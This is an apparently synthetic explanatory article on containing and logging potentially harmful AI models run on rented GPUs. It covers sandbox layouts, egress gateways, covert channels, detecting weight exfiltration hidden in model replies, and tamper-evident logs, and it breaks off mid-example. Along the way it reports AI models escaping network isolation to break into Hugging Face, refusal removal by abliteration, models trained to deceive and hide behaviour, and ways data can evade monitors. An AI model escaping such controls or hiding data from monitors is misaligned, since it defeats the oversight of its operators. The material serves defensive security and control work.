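# Sandboxing and logging for potentially harmful AI models on rented GPUs

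## The hosted model, the rented node and the parties involved

An organisation can use sandboxing and logging as controls on an AI model that could do harm. Sandboxing means running software in an environment that limits what it can read, change and contact. Logging means recording what the software received, what it produced and what happened next. Both are harder on rented hardware, because another company owns the machine and can reach parts of it that the organisation cannot.

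Large language models need graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Servers full of GPUs are expensive, so renting is common. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the model and rents the machines. The *provider* is the company that owns the machines and rents them out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case that gives one reason to take sandboxing and logging seriously. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got round the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

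### Who runs such models

Government testers are one group that runs models on cloud GPUs. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with open weights. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves, and anyone can run a model whose developer has published them. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud-based H200 and B200 GPUs, which are NVIDIA data-centre chips, and checked the installation by reproducing a benchmark score that the developer had reported.

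Testers often want to know what a model can do without safeguards. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with closed American models whose system-level safeguards were off for the test. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, and in one of ten attempts it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The simulation had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path to the goal, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-defended targets. It is still a fair indication of what a model on a tester's rented machine may be able to do.

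Red teams, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, and academic researchers edit the refusals out of the weights. The usual method, abliteration, finds the internal pattern that accompanies refusal and removes it without retraining the model, which takes little compute. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, applied several variants to ten models, using a workstation and two single-GPU machines rented from Massed Compute. On the larger rented machine, a complete search for the best edit by the older, direction-based methods took a median of 18 minutes. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI's researchers similarly judge that anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

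Editing a model to remove its refusals can also change its other behavior. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, gave original and abliterated versions of two models a decision task that the originals never refused, so any difference had to be a side effect. One abliterated model expressed less confidence than its original and the other expressed more. An operator who relies on the developer's published safety tests is therefore relying on tests of a different model. This matters more once the model can act, and *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) covers refusal-reduced models working as autonomous security agents.

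Other researchers deliberately train harmful behaviour into a model. They call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists breed to study a disease. *How to train your model organism* (2026) notes that Hubinger and colleagues did this in 2024, when they trained language models to be deceptive and then measured whether the behaviour persisted. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to find out which auditing methods uncover hidden behaviour. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was trained not to confess when questioned. Some of the auditing methods read or alter the model's internal activations, which requires access to the weights. This is a large part of why such researchers host models themselves instead of paying a developer for access.

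### Tokens and actions

Harm can start in two places, and each needs different controls. The *inference node* is the GPU machine that holds the model's weights and computes its outputs, which are tokens, pieces of text usually a few characters long. A token does nothing by itself. If the model writes a command that would delete a database, the inference node has only produced text, and the database is intact.

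The *tool sandbox* is the isolated machine that runs the commands and code the model writes. OpenAI describes its own as "isolated virtual computers in the cloud". A program that researchers call a harness sits between the node and the sandbox. It reads the model's output, sends any command to the sandbox, and returns the result to the model as new input. The model then writes its next command. A long test can repeat this cycle many times without a person looking at any of it. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro used this type of harness.

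The inference node holds the model weights, which are worth stealing, but it needs very little network access. Once the operator has loaded the weights, the node only has to receive prompts, return tokens and send out records. The tool sandbox, by contrast, should hold nothing of value, and the operator can destroy it after each task, but realistic work often requires it to fetch software packages or contact other machines. Its risk comes from *egress*, the network traffic that leaves the isolated environment.

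The two should therefore not share a machine. If they do, a single software boundary separates running code written by the model from the model's weights.

### Three forms of rental

The *kernel* is the core of an operating system and controls which programs may use the processor, the memory and the attached devices. It operates each device through a *driver*. *Firmware* is software stored in the hardware itself, which starts before the kernel and runs beneath it. A *virtual machine* is an imitation of a whole computer, with its own kernel. The *hypervisor* is the software on the physical host that creates virtual machines and keeps them apart. A *container* is a lighter alternative, a set of programs with their own files and network address, which the host's kernel separates from everything else. All containers on a host share its kernel. A *firewall* allows or blocks network connections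 according to rules.

The most complete form of rental is a whole physical server, known as bare metal. CoreWeave, an American GPU cloud, rents these out with no hypervisor, each dedicated to one customer. The provider keeps some control through a data processing unit (DPU) in every server, a network card whose own processors work in isolation from the server's main processor. According to CoreWeave, its software on the DPU handles firewalling and encryption, sets which private networks the server belongs to, and checks the DPU's firmware. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a comparison of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that the provider needs this because, without a hypervisor, it has to keep its customers apart somewhere else.

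Unlike a rule in the server's kernel, a firewall rule on the DPU should stay in force even if code written by the model takes over that kernel. But the DPU belongs to the provider, so the operator can only request a rule, test it, and trust the provider to keep it in place.

The middle form is a virtual machine with one or more GPUs assigned to it. The operator chooses the kernel, drivers and firewall rules inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* leaves the host's firmware, the hypervisor and the assignment of GPUs to whoever runs the platform. Young's rented machines had 16 virtual processors each, which suggests they were parts of larger servers.

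The third form is a container on a shared host. Runpod rents GPUs this way and reserves each one for a single customer while the container runs, but the host, which typically has four to eight GPUs, can run other customers' containers at the same time. The operator chooses the software in the container but does not control the kernel. Google Cloud's *Security design overview* for its Cloud Run service describes the boundary around a container as weaker than the one a virtual machine monitor enforces.

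| | Whole physical server | Virtual machine with a GPU | Container on a shared host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Operator, unless the provider manages the system image | Operator inside the virtual machine, provider on the host | Provider |
| GPU driver | Operator, with the same exception | Operator | Provider |
| Firewall | Operator on the server, provider on the network card and beyond | Operator inside the virtual machine, provider outside it | Mostly provider |
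| Firmware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Other customers on the machine | No | Possible | Possible |

Firmware stays with the provider in every column. The firewall row probably matters most, because an operator who rents only a container usually cannot install network rules beneath it and must use whatever the provider offers.

Rental can also add connections that the operator didn't build. CoreWeave runs a proxy in each region that stores copies of container images, the packaged software from which containers start. A server that requests an image by a changeable label such as "latest" may receive an older stored copy, so CoreWeave advises customers to request images by digest, a fingerprint of the exact contents. An older copy could lack a recent security fix that the operator's sandbox depends on.

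### Four adversaries

The model itself can be an adversary through its outputs, even if no person intends harm. For example, a model in a security exercise may write code that leaves the sandbox and attacks a real company's server because the answer to its task appears to be there. Controls against this adversary have to contain code that is already running inside the sandbox.

An outsider with a stolen password could ask a model without refusals for working malicious software. It would be worse if a thief copied the weights. AISI points out that copies of open models can run on private systems beyond any monitoring. The same would be true of a stolen copy of an edited model, so the operator's logs would not show how it was used after the theft.

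*Another tenant* is another customer on the same hardware. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, defines container escape as breaking out of a container through a vulnerability to gain access to the host and its other containers. A tenant who did this on a shared host could read the operator's prompts or copy the model's weights. Renting a whole server keeps other tenants off the machine, but not off the provider's network.

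The provider or its staff could read the operator's data. NVIDIA gives the example of a host administrator who reads the memory of a customer's virtual machine, which ordinarily contains the weights and current conversations in readable form while the model runs. The operator may not know whose staff have this access. Runpod offers a "Community Cloud" of machines that belong to individual suppliers, alongside its data-centre service, and customers told SemiAnalysis that Runpod does not state which underlying hardware provider they will get.

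A control that works well against one of these may be useless against another. For example, encrypting a machine's memory so that the provider's staff cannot read it does not limit what the model writes, and a strict firewall around the tool sandbox does not stop an administrator on the inference node's host.

The provider also shares responsibility for security, but only in part. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE* (GKE is its service for running containers) makes an organisation that runs its own model responsible for security at every layer: the infrastructure configuration, the model and the application. For the model layer, it recommends training for safety or choosing a model with suitable safety properties. An operator who has deliberately removed the model's refusals has given up most of that layer's protection and has to compensate with stronger controls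 on the infrastructure and application.

### The layout and a worked example

In a layout that keeps these risks apart, a *client* (a person or test program) sends a prompt to a *request gateway*, which checks the client's identity, limits how much it can ask, and copies the request to the log. Only the gateway can open a connection to the *inference node*. The node returns tokens to the gateway, where the harness runs, and the harness passes any command to the *tool sandbox*. The node and the sandbox have no direct link.

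All permitted traffic leaving the sandbox must pass through the *egress gateway*, a single machine or process. The gateway is *default-deny*, meaning it blocks every connection that the operator has not expressly allowed. Some allowed connections lead to a *shared service*, a system such as a package mirror that several sandboxes may reach and that has connections of its own. Traffic could bypass the gateway through those connections.

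A *log collector* receives records from all the machines and forwards them to the *log store*. The log store sits in a separate cloud account with separate passwords, so that taking over the monitored machines does not give someone the power to erase the records. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends write-once storage for transcripts of what its models do. Objects in this kind of storage cannot be changed or deleted until a set date.

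Much of this is ordinary cloud practice. Google Cloud's guide recommends servers without public internet access, network rules that deny by default, sandboxes for code that a model generates, and central logs. It also advises against logging prompts and answers unless the customer's policy explicitly permits it, which protects the privacy of ordinary users. That advice fits badly when an operator hosts a model because it may do harm. The prompts and answers are then the main evidence, so the operator needs a policy that permits keeping them.

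The layout is not sealed, because operators have to load weights, install updates and receive alerts. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI's redesigned research system runs frontier training without live internet access but, according to OpenAI, still needs some connections to outside networks to run and monitor experiments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) therefore describes several layers, with sandboxes inside virtual machines inside a network perimeter, and advises against relying on sandboxing alone.

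A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, fills one terabyte (1 TB) when stored at 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter. The H200 in Young's study had about 151 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need seven such GPUs. Eight hold about 1.2 TB, which leaves about 200 gigabytes for the inference software and the working memory of each conversation. The inference node for such a model is a complete eight-GPU server, or a virtual machine or container that uses all the GPUs in one.

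Suppose the model serves 64 sessions at once and produces 50 tokens a second in each, for a total of 3,200 tokens a second, or about 276 million a day. At roughly four bytes per token, a common rule of thumb for English text, its output is 12.8 kilobytes a second, or 1.1 gigabytes a day, not counting prompts and tool results. An ordinary disk can hold years of this output, but no team could read even one day's worth. The model's weights take up 1 TB, about as much as 900 days of output.

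## What theory says isolation can guarantee

The layout relies on a few components that check what crosses a boundary, mainly the egress gateway. Computer scientists worked out what such a component must do, and what it cannot do, in the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of experts to study the problem. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the panel's conclusions. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could run any program on the machine. A barrier around the whole system would not stop this user, who is already inside it. The tool sandbox presents the same problem, because the operator deliberately lets the model run code there.

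### The reference monitor

The panel's solution was the *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program may do. A monitor has to meet three conditions:

- The system must invoke it every time, without exception.
- Programs must not be able to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

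Anderson gives a reason for each condition. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same conditions. If a program can alter the monitor, the monitor's checks are worthless. If the monitor is too large to analyse, nobody can know whether it works correctly in every case.

A Honeywell computer of the time met none of the three requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse and testers had broken into it several times.

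An egress gateway is a reference monitor for network connections. For the gateway to check every connection, the sandbox must have no other way out, such as a second network card or a name-lookup service that it contacts directly. Other routes are harder to rule out on a rented machine because the provider may add its own, such as CoreWeave's regional image proxy.

To resist tampering, the gateway should at least have a different kernel from the code it controls. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts an AI agent and its tools in one virtual machine and the gateway in another, and uses processor features to isolate the two from each other and from the host. The design assumes that the agent has already taken over the kernel of its own virtual machine. Even then, the gateway's rules on files and network connections should hold.

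Most gateways fail the size requirement. The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Airlock's includes the processor, its firmware and everything in the gateway's virtual machine, from the kernel to the logging service. A modern general-purpose kernel is much larger than the system that the panel judged too large to analyse. Operators therefore test their gateways instead of proving them correct. Anderson wrote that if a team of attackers fails to get in, the system's security is still unknown.

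Even a perfect monitor can only check whether a connection is on the allowlist, not what it is used for. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of permitted remote services from their guarantee.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller, the program that started it. He pointed out that a leak is harder to notice than a wrong answer, because a program that leaks its input usually leaves no sign of it.

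Lampson sorted leaks into three kinds. A *storage channel* is a place where the confined program can write and someone else can read, such as a temporary file. A *legitimate channel* is an output the program is supposed to produce. His example is the bill for the program's services, whose amounts could encode a hidden message. A *covert channel* is something nobody intended for communication, such as the load the program puts on the machine, which another program can observe as a slowdown. Later writers usually call storage channels covert as well.

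The strictest rule against leaks is total isolation, which forbids a program to call any other program. Lampson called this "quite impractical", since even an ordinary request to the operating system can leak information. His alternative is *masking*, in which the caller decides everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the caller could fix the amount of the program's bill in advance.

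*IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) applies a modern form of masking to network traffic. The system runs on a DPU, a network card with its own processors. It sends encrypted packets of a fixed size at fixed intervals, filling them with dummy data when there is nothing to send, so someone watching the network sees the same pattern whatever the server is doing. With this system, fine-tuning two Llama 3 models took 2.1% to 4.1% longer, and the peak speed of batch inference fell by 1.4%. These workloads already have regular traffic, so a service that answers people at unpredictable times might slow down more. The customer also has to trust the provider's hardware and control the DPU, which isn't possible on a cloud that reserves the DPU for its own software.

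Masking cannot cover the content of the model's answers, because a caller who could decide an answer in advance would already know it and would not need the model. An answer that can take *N* different forms can carry up to log₂ *N* bits of information. Even a model limited to yes or no can pass on one bit per answer, or a thousand bits in a thousand answers. An operator can reduce this capacity by restricting the format or number of answers, but can eliminate it only by making the model useless.

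Lampson's definition allows a program to communicate with its caller. This exception is too broad for a hosted model, because the client who receives the answers may be an outsider with a stolen password, and because the harness passes some of the answers to the tool sandbox as commands.

### Reaching the internet through a permitted service

Lampson also gave the rule that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, the called program must be confined too. The same reasoning applies to machines on a network. The model can potentially reach any machine at the end of a chain of permitted connections that starts at the sandbox. A firewall rule may block one connection, but isolation requires that no such chain remain.

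The following network has five machines:

| Machine | May open connections to | Steps from the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Tool sandbox | Egress gateway | 0 |
| Egress gateway | Package mirror, log collector | 1 |
| Package mirror | Outside server | 2 |
| Log collector | None of the other four | 2 |
| Outside server | None of the other four | 3 |

The gateway blocks traffic to the outside server, so an operator who tries to contact that server from the sandbox will see the attempt fail. This does not show that the sandbox is isolated, because the package mirror, which keeps copies of public software packages, has its own internet connection for fetching new ones. If code in the sandbox can get the mirror to contact the outside server, the model has a way out through three permitted connections, even though the gateway is working correctly. The log collector is just as close to the sandbox but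 does not lead to the outside server.

An arrow shows only what is possible, so a mirror may never be usable as a relay if it hands out a fixed set of packages and ignores all other requests. But the isolation then depends on the mirror's software, which belongs in the trusted computing base and needs the same scrutiny as the gateway's. It is safer to disconnect the mirror from the internet and have staff load approved packages onto it. A shared package service failed in one of the 2026 incidents, so the risk is a practical one.

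The graph can also change without the operator noticing. If an administrator gives the mirror a new connection, every sandbox that uses the mirror can reach further, even though the gateway's rules haven't changed. Anderson described the general problem in 1972, when he wrote that networked computers accept each other's messages on the doubtful assumption that the sender is secure.

### How long a theft would take

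An operator who cannot close a channel can still limit how much data it carries. Lampson suggested this as an alternative that takes fewer resources than masking. The model in the running example has 1 TB of weights, or 8 trillion bits. The table compares the time needed to send these weights with the time needed to send a typical 32-byte encryption key, ignoring network delay.

| Channel | Rate | 1 TB of weights | 32-byte key |
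|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted link | 10 Gbit/s | about 13 minutes | 26 nanoseconds |
| Restricted link | 1 Mbit/s | about 93 days | 0.26 milliseconds |
| Text output of 64 sessions, at 4 bytes a token | 12.8 kilobytes/s | about 2.5 years | 2.5 milliseconds |

Only an automatic response can stop an intrusion that is over in 13 minutes. Ninety-three days is enough time for a security team to notice and intervene, and after two and a half years the stolen model may no longer be worth much. The limit has to apply to all the operator's machines combined, because a thief who controls several copies of the inference node could take a different part of the weights from each.

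A rate limit protects model weights only because they are so large. At 1 Mbit/s, stealing the weights takes three months, but stealing a key takes a quarter of a millisecond. The limit is also useless against harmful commands, since a 200-byte instruction to delete a database takes 1.6 milliseconds to send.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a thief who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the small key that unlocks it. An operator who relies on a rate limit should therefore keep such keys off the inference node.

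### Recomputing the model's answers

An outsider or a member of the provider's staff who has taken over the inference node could hide pieces of the weights in replies that look normal. The request gateway has to let replies through, so it can't block this channel. Rinberg and colleagues propose recomputing a sample of the replies on a second machine and looking for differences.

The method works because a model's output is nearly repeatable. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a routine called the sampler picks one using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value, the *seed*. A second machine with the same weights, prompt and seed should pick the same tokens. In the proposed system, the server that passes messages between clients and the node (the request gateway in the running example) logs every prompt, reply and seed. An isolated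 verification server then picks records at random and checks them against a trusted copy of the model. It can check every position of a finished reply in one pass, which is several times faster than generating the reply.

Checking a small sample of replies can be enough to catch a thief who repeatedly hides data in them. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one such reply.

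Repeated runs do not match exactly, however. GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. The verification server therefore estimates how likely an honest machine with the same seed would have been to produce each token, and flags the unlikely ones. A thief who wants to avoid flags can only use tokens that pass. If *k* tokens would pass at some position, that position can carry at most log₂ *k* bits of stolen data. Most positions have only one plausible token, so they can carry none.

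Rinberg and colleagues prove a limit on sending hidden messages in a model's replies. They score each reply in bits, with less likely replies scoring higher, and flag any reply that averages more than *τ* bits per token. At most 2^(*ℓτ*) different replies of *ℓ* tokens can pass this check. The chance of getting a hidden *n*-bit message through in one reply is therefore at most 2^(*ℓτ* − *n*), even if the receiver knows the seed.

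A tighter theorem assumes that the receiver does not know the seed and that the thief has little time to search for convenient replies. If a fraction *p* of positions have *q* acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the capacity is only slightly more than *p* log₂ *q* bits per token. The experiments suggest that *p* is about 0.02 and *q* is about 2, which gives roughly 0.02 bits per token. The researchers call this a simplified picture, because a thief could choose prompts that produce more near-ties. They call another theorem stronger still, but its printed formula gives about 0.86 bits at the same values, so the formula probably contains an error.

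They also measured the capacity on four open models, using 500 prompts. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, hidden data could amount to less than 0.5% of what an unchecked channel could carry, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit for any method of hiding data, and real thieves would probably manage less.

The researchers estimate that an unchecked token can carry about 16 bits, half the four bytes assumed in the table above. If 0.5% of that remains after checking, each token carries 0.08 bits, and the running example's 3,200 tokens a second carry 256 bits a second. At this rate, stealing the weights would take about a thousand years, but stealing a 32-byte (256-bit) key would take one second.

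The rate of false positives is less certain, because the abstract gives it as below 10⁻² (one token in a hundred) but the list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (one in ten thousand). For the example's 276 million tokens a day, the first rate would mean up to 2.8 million false flags and the second about 28,000. Either way, the operator needs a rule for when flags should raise an alarm, which Rinberg and colleagues leave the operator to choose.

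*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious class. In simulated runs of 250 replies, the rule raised a false alarm in at least 98% of the honest runs. It also missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed.

Their own test gathers evidence over many replies. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by a new factor after each reply. The factor can exceed 1 only if the reply contains a kind of mismatch the test is designed to detect. Otherwise it lies between 0.5 and 1. The researchers used replies from a machine they knew to be honest to set the factors so that an honest machine's expected score never rises. By Ville's inequality, the chance that an honest machine's score ever reaches 200 is then at most 0.5%, however long the monitoring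 lasts. They allow another 0.5% for errors in measuring the honest machine, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

This test caught every simulated attack by a thief without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. It was much less reliable against a thief who knew the seed. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the 200-fold figure, it caught none of these attacks, even at the highest rate tested, 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a thief could leak about 2,100 bits over 250 replies (about 70,000 tokens), enough for eight 32-byte keys. The simulations reused a single set of 250 replies per model and setting, so detection rates on other workloads could be quite different.

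### What the proof assumes

Unlike testing, a proof like this covers every way of hiding data in the replies, including ways nobody has thought of yet. But it holds only under its assumptions, and an operator has to check each of them on the actual machines.

The proof also covers only one kind of harm, because the check establishes only that the inference node computed its replies correctly. If the model itself writes a destructive command, the second machine will compute the same command and the check will pass. Rinberg and colleagues likewise exclude the case of a model revealing its own weights, which they treat as intended behaviour. For an operator who hosts a model because it may do harm, verification protects the node but does not limit the commands the model sends to the sandbox.

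The verification server must be trustworthy. If the operator rents both machines from the same provider, an administrator there might be able to alter both, so the verification server should preferably belong to someone else. It also needs enough memory for the whole model, which in the running example means another eight GPUs.

The thief must not be able to predict which replies the server will check, or to choose the random numbers. The paper's threat model lets outsiders set the seed of their own requests, but its appendix rules this out. The appendix's rule is safer, and an operator can enforce it by generating all seeds outside the inference node.

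The proof also assumes that information can leave only through the replies. It does not cover information carried by the timing of replies, for example. Regular traffic of the kind Lee and colleagues describe could reduce this leak, with some loss of speed.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also require the prompts, model, hardware and software to stay the same as when they measured the honest machine. This is hard to ensure on rented hardware, where the provider may replace a GPU, and in a test programme whose prompts change with every experiment. Each change may require a new measurement on a machine the operator has good reason to trust.

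Finally, the log must be complete and accurate. If the node can send a reply that nobody records, or if someone can replace a record before the check, the verification server will compare the wrong text and find nothing unusual.

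## What cryptography proves about a log

Cryptography can make a log *tamper-evident*, which means that an auditor can detect later changes to a record, but it cannot prevent those changes. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, note that preventing deletion takes a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a paper printout. The equivalent in the cloud is write-once storage.

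### Hash chains

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte digest. Changing one letter of the input gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest.

In a hash chain, each digest covers both the new entry and the digest before it. If *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, then

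*c*ₙ = H(*c*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ)

Suppose an auditor has a copy of *c*₁₀₀₀. If someone changes entry 400, then *c*₄₀₀ changes, which changes *c*₄₀₁, and so on up to *c*₁₀₀₀. When the auditor recomputes the chain, the final digest doesn't match the copy, so the auditor knows that at least one of the first 1,000 entries is not the original.

The protection comes entirely from the copy that the auditor keeps elsewhere. An intruder who can edit the log can also recalculate every digest, and the new chain will look sound. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a log for AI agents by editing it at ten positions among 10,000 synthetic events. With a hash chain alone, their checker detected nine of the ten edits. It missed the edit to the last entry because no later digest depended on that entry. Even this result overstates the protection a chain gives. The test edits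 must have left the later digests unchanged, since recalculating them would have hidden all ten edits.

### Keys that the machine erases

A hash chain uses no secret, so an intruder can recalculate it. A *message authentication code* (MAC) is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key, and nobody without the key can produce a valid tag. But a machine that tags its own log has to hold the key, so an intruder who takes over the machine gets the key too.

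Schneier and Kelsey's solution is to replace the key after every entry. The logging machine starts with a secret key *A*₀, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For entry *n* it does the following:

1. It derives an encryption key from *A*ₙ and the entry's type, and encrypts the entry.
2. It adds the encrypted entry and its type to a hash chain, which gives the digest *Y*ₙ.
3. It computes the tag *Z*ₙ = MAC(*A*ₙ, *Y*ₙ) and writes it to the log.
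4. It computes the next key, *A*ₙ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", *A*ₙ), and overwrites *A*ₙ.

A hash function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An intruder who takes over after entry 1,000 finds *A*₁₀₀₁ in memory and can compute every later key from it, but not *A*₁₀₀₀ or any earlier one. The journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999), states that the intruder cannot read the entries written before the takeover, and cannot change or destroy them without detection. The trusted machine still has *A*₀, so it can derive all the keys and check the whole log. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) covers the general property, in which a scheme is forward-secure if stealing the current key does not help the thief compromise anything the earlier keys protected.

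The intruder can still cut entries off the end, because entries 1 to 900 form a valid log with valid tags. Schneier and Kelsey therefore end every log with a closing entry, which the intruder cannot forge at position 901 without *A*₉₀₁. A missing closing entry is suspicious, but a crash also leaves the log without one.

Checking the tags requires the same keys as making them, so anyone who can check this log can also forge it. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter object that such schemes cannot support public audits. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography so that an auditor can check a log without being able to write one. This requires more computation, which matters on a machine that logs thousands of events a second.

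The weakest assumption on rented hardware is that the machine can permanently erase a key. An administrator at the provider who copied a virtual machine's memory when the key was *A*₁₀₀ could forge every entry from number 100 onwards. Evolving keys therefore protect the log from an outsider or from code that has broken out of the sandbox, but not from the provider.

If the connection to the trusted machine is fast and reliable, Schneier and Kelsey recommend the simpler method of sending each entry there as soon as it is written. The model in the running example writes so little text that the operator can easily do this for prompts and replies. This is harder for the tool sandbox, because a busy kernel can produce many thousands of records a second and the code most likely to attack those records runs on the same machine.

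### Nitro, a logger for busy machines

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a logger for such kernel records. Nitro records *system calls*, the requests programs make to the kernel, for example to open a file or a network connection. Many loggers queue these records and write them out a little later, so an intruder who gains full control in the meantime may be able to alter them. Nitro instead tags each record inside the kernel as the call happens.

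Nitro uses *eBPF*, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they cannot crash it or loop forever. The operator needs to control the kernel but not modify it, so someone who rents only a container usually cannot use Nitro.

Nitro keeps a secret key *K*, a secret state *S* and a single running tag *T*. For each record *M*, it updates the tag with

*T* ← *T* ⊕ G(*K*, *M*)

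where G is a MAC and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. It then derives a new key and a new state from *S* and overwrites the old ones. From time to time it also derives a mask *X* from the state and saves *T* ⊕ *X* in the log. KennyLoggings, an earlier system, saved its tags without a mask, so an intruder could delete the latest records and put an older tag back in place. In Nitro's log the saved tags are useless to an intruder. The auditor, who knows the starting key and state, can recompute them to find out how far the log is intact.

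The security definition is a game in which the attacker chooses the *q* records in the log and then receives the current key and state, the final tag and all the masked tags. The attacker wins by producing a log in which at least one of the *q* records is missing or different, together with a tag that the auditor accepts. Zhao and colleagues prove that the chance of winning is at most the chance of breaking the underlying functions plus 2^(−*τ*), the chance of guessing a tag of *τ* bits. Nitro's tags have 64 bits, so a guess succeeds about once in 18 billion billion tries. The attacker can win the same game against KennyLoggings every time.

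The proof assumes that the kernel tags the records of a break-in before the intruder gains full control, and that the intruder cannot read the kernel's secrets before then. It also assumes that overwritten keys are gone, but a provider with copies of the memory could recover them.

Most of Nitro's speed comes from giving each processor core its own key, state and tag, so that cores never wait for one another. Its records are also small. In one test they averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for the standard Linux logger. Zhao and colleagues ran it on virtual machines with 36 logical cores under seven heavy loads, 30 times each:

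- a simulated mail server
- a web server under test traffic
- a script that repeats a shell command
- a program that constantly reads and writes
- a search that lists file names
- the archiving of a system folder
- the compilation of the Linux kernel

They report that their logger added 10 to 25 times less processor time than existing systems under these loads, and 2 to 10 times less with ordinary software such as a web browser. They also measured how many records each logger dropped.

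| Logger | Tamper-evident | Lowest loss | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 30.9% | 98.0% |
| eAudit with Nitro's tags added | Yes | 9.8% | 52.1% |
| eAudit | No | 0% | 4.9% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% | 2.2% |

Only QuickLog2 lost 31% to 98% of its data, although the paper's summary gives that range for other systems in general. eAudit, which has no tamper evidence, lost less than 5%. Nitro's achievement is to add tamper evidence without losing more data than a good ordinary logger. The second row suggests that this is hard to do by adding tags to an existing design. Zhao and colleagues chose Nitro's buffer settings by comparing 1,764 combinations on the same seven loads, so Nitro may lose more data on other loads.

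The 2.2% loss, or one record in 46, occurred under the read-and-write load. If the logger drops a record before tagging it, the log still passes the auditor's check, but if it drops the record after tagging, the log fails even though nobody tampered with it. Operators should therefore count dropped records separately and investigate any sudden burst.

A variant called Nitro-R drops records identical to one from the previous second. This removed 88% of records in the stress tests and half in the ordinary ones. Zhao and colleagues recommend the plain version where integrity matters more, and an operator testing a harmful model should probably follow that advice. The number of times code in the sandbox attempts a forbidden request is part of the evidence, and Nitro-R may keep only one record of a thousand identical attempts made in a second.

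### Merkle trees

To check one entry against a hash chain, an auditor has to process all the entries between that entry and a trusted digest. Crosby and Wallach estimate in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that this takes about 800 MB of data for a random entry in a log of 80 million. Their prototype needs 3 KB. It uses a *Merkle tree*, which hashes the entries in pairs, then repeatedly hashes pairs of the results until a single digest, the *root*, covers the whole log.

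For a log of eight entries, the log keeper (whoever runs the log store) computes four levels:

- Entries: *h*₁ = H(*e*₁), *h*₂ = H(*e*₂), and so on to *h*₈
- Pairs: *h*₁₋₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), and in the same way *h*₃₋₄, *h*₅₋₆ and *h*₇₋₈
- Fours: *h*₁₋₄ = H(*h*₁₋₂ ‖ *h*₃₋₄) and *h*₅₋₈ = H(*h*₅₋₆ ‖ *h*₇₋₈)
- Root: *R*₈ = H(*h*₁₋₄ ‖ *h*₅₋₈)

Suppose an auditor has *R*₈ and wants to know whether entry 3 is in the log. The log keeper hands over the entry and three hashes: *h*₄, *h*₁₋₂ and *h*₅₋₈. The auditor then computes

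1. *h*₃ = H(*e*₃)
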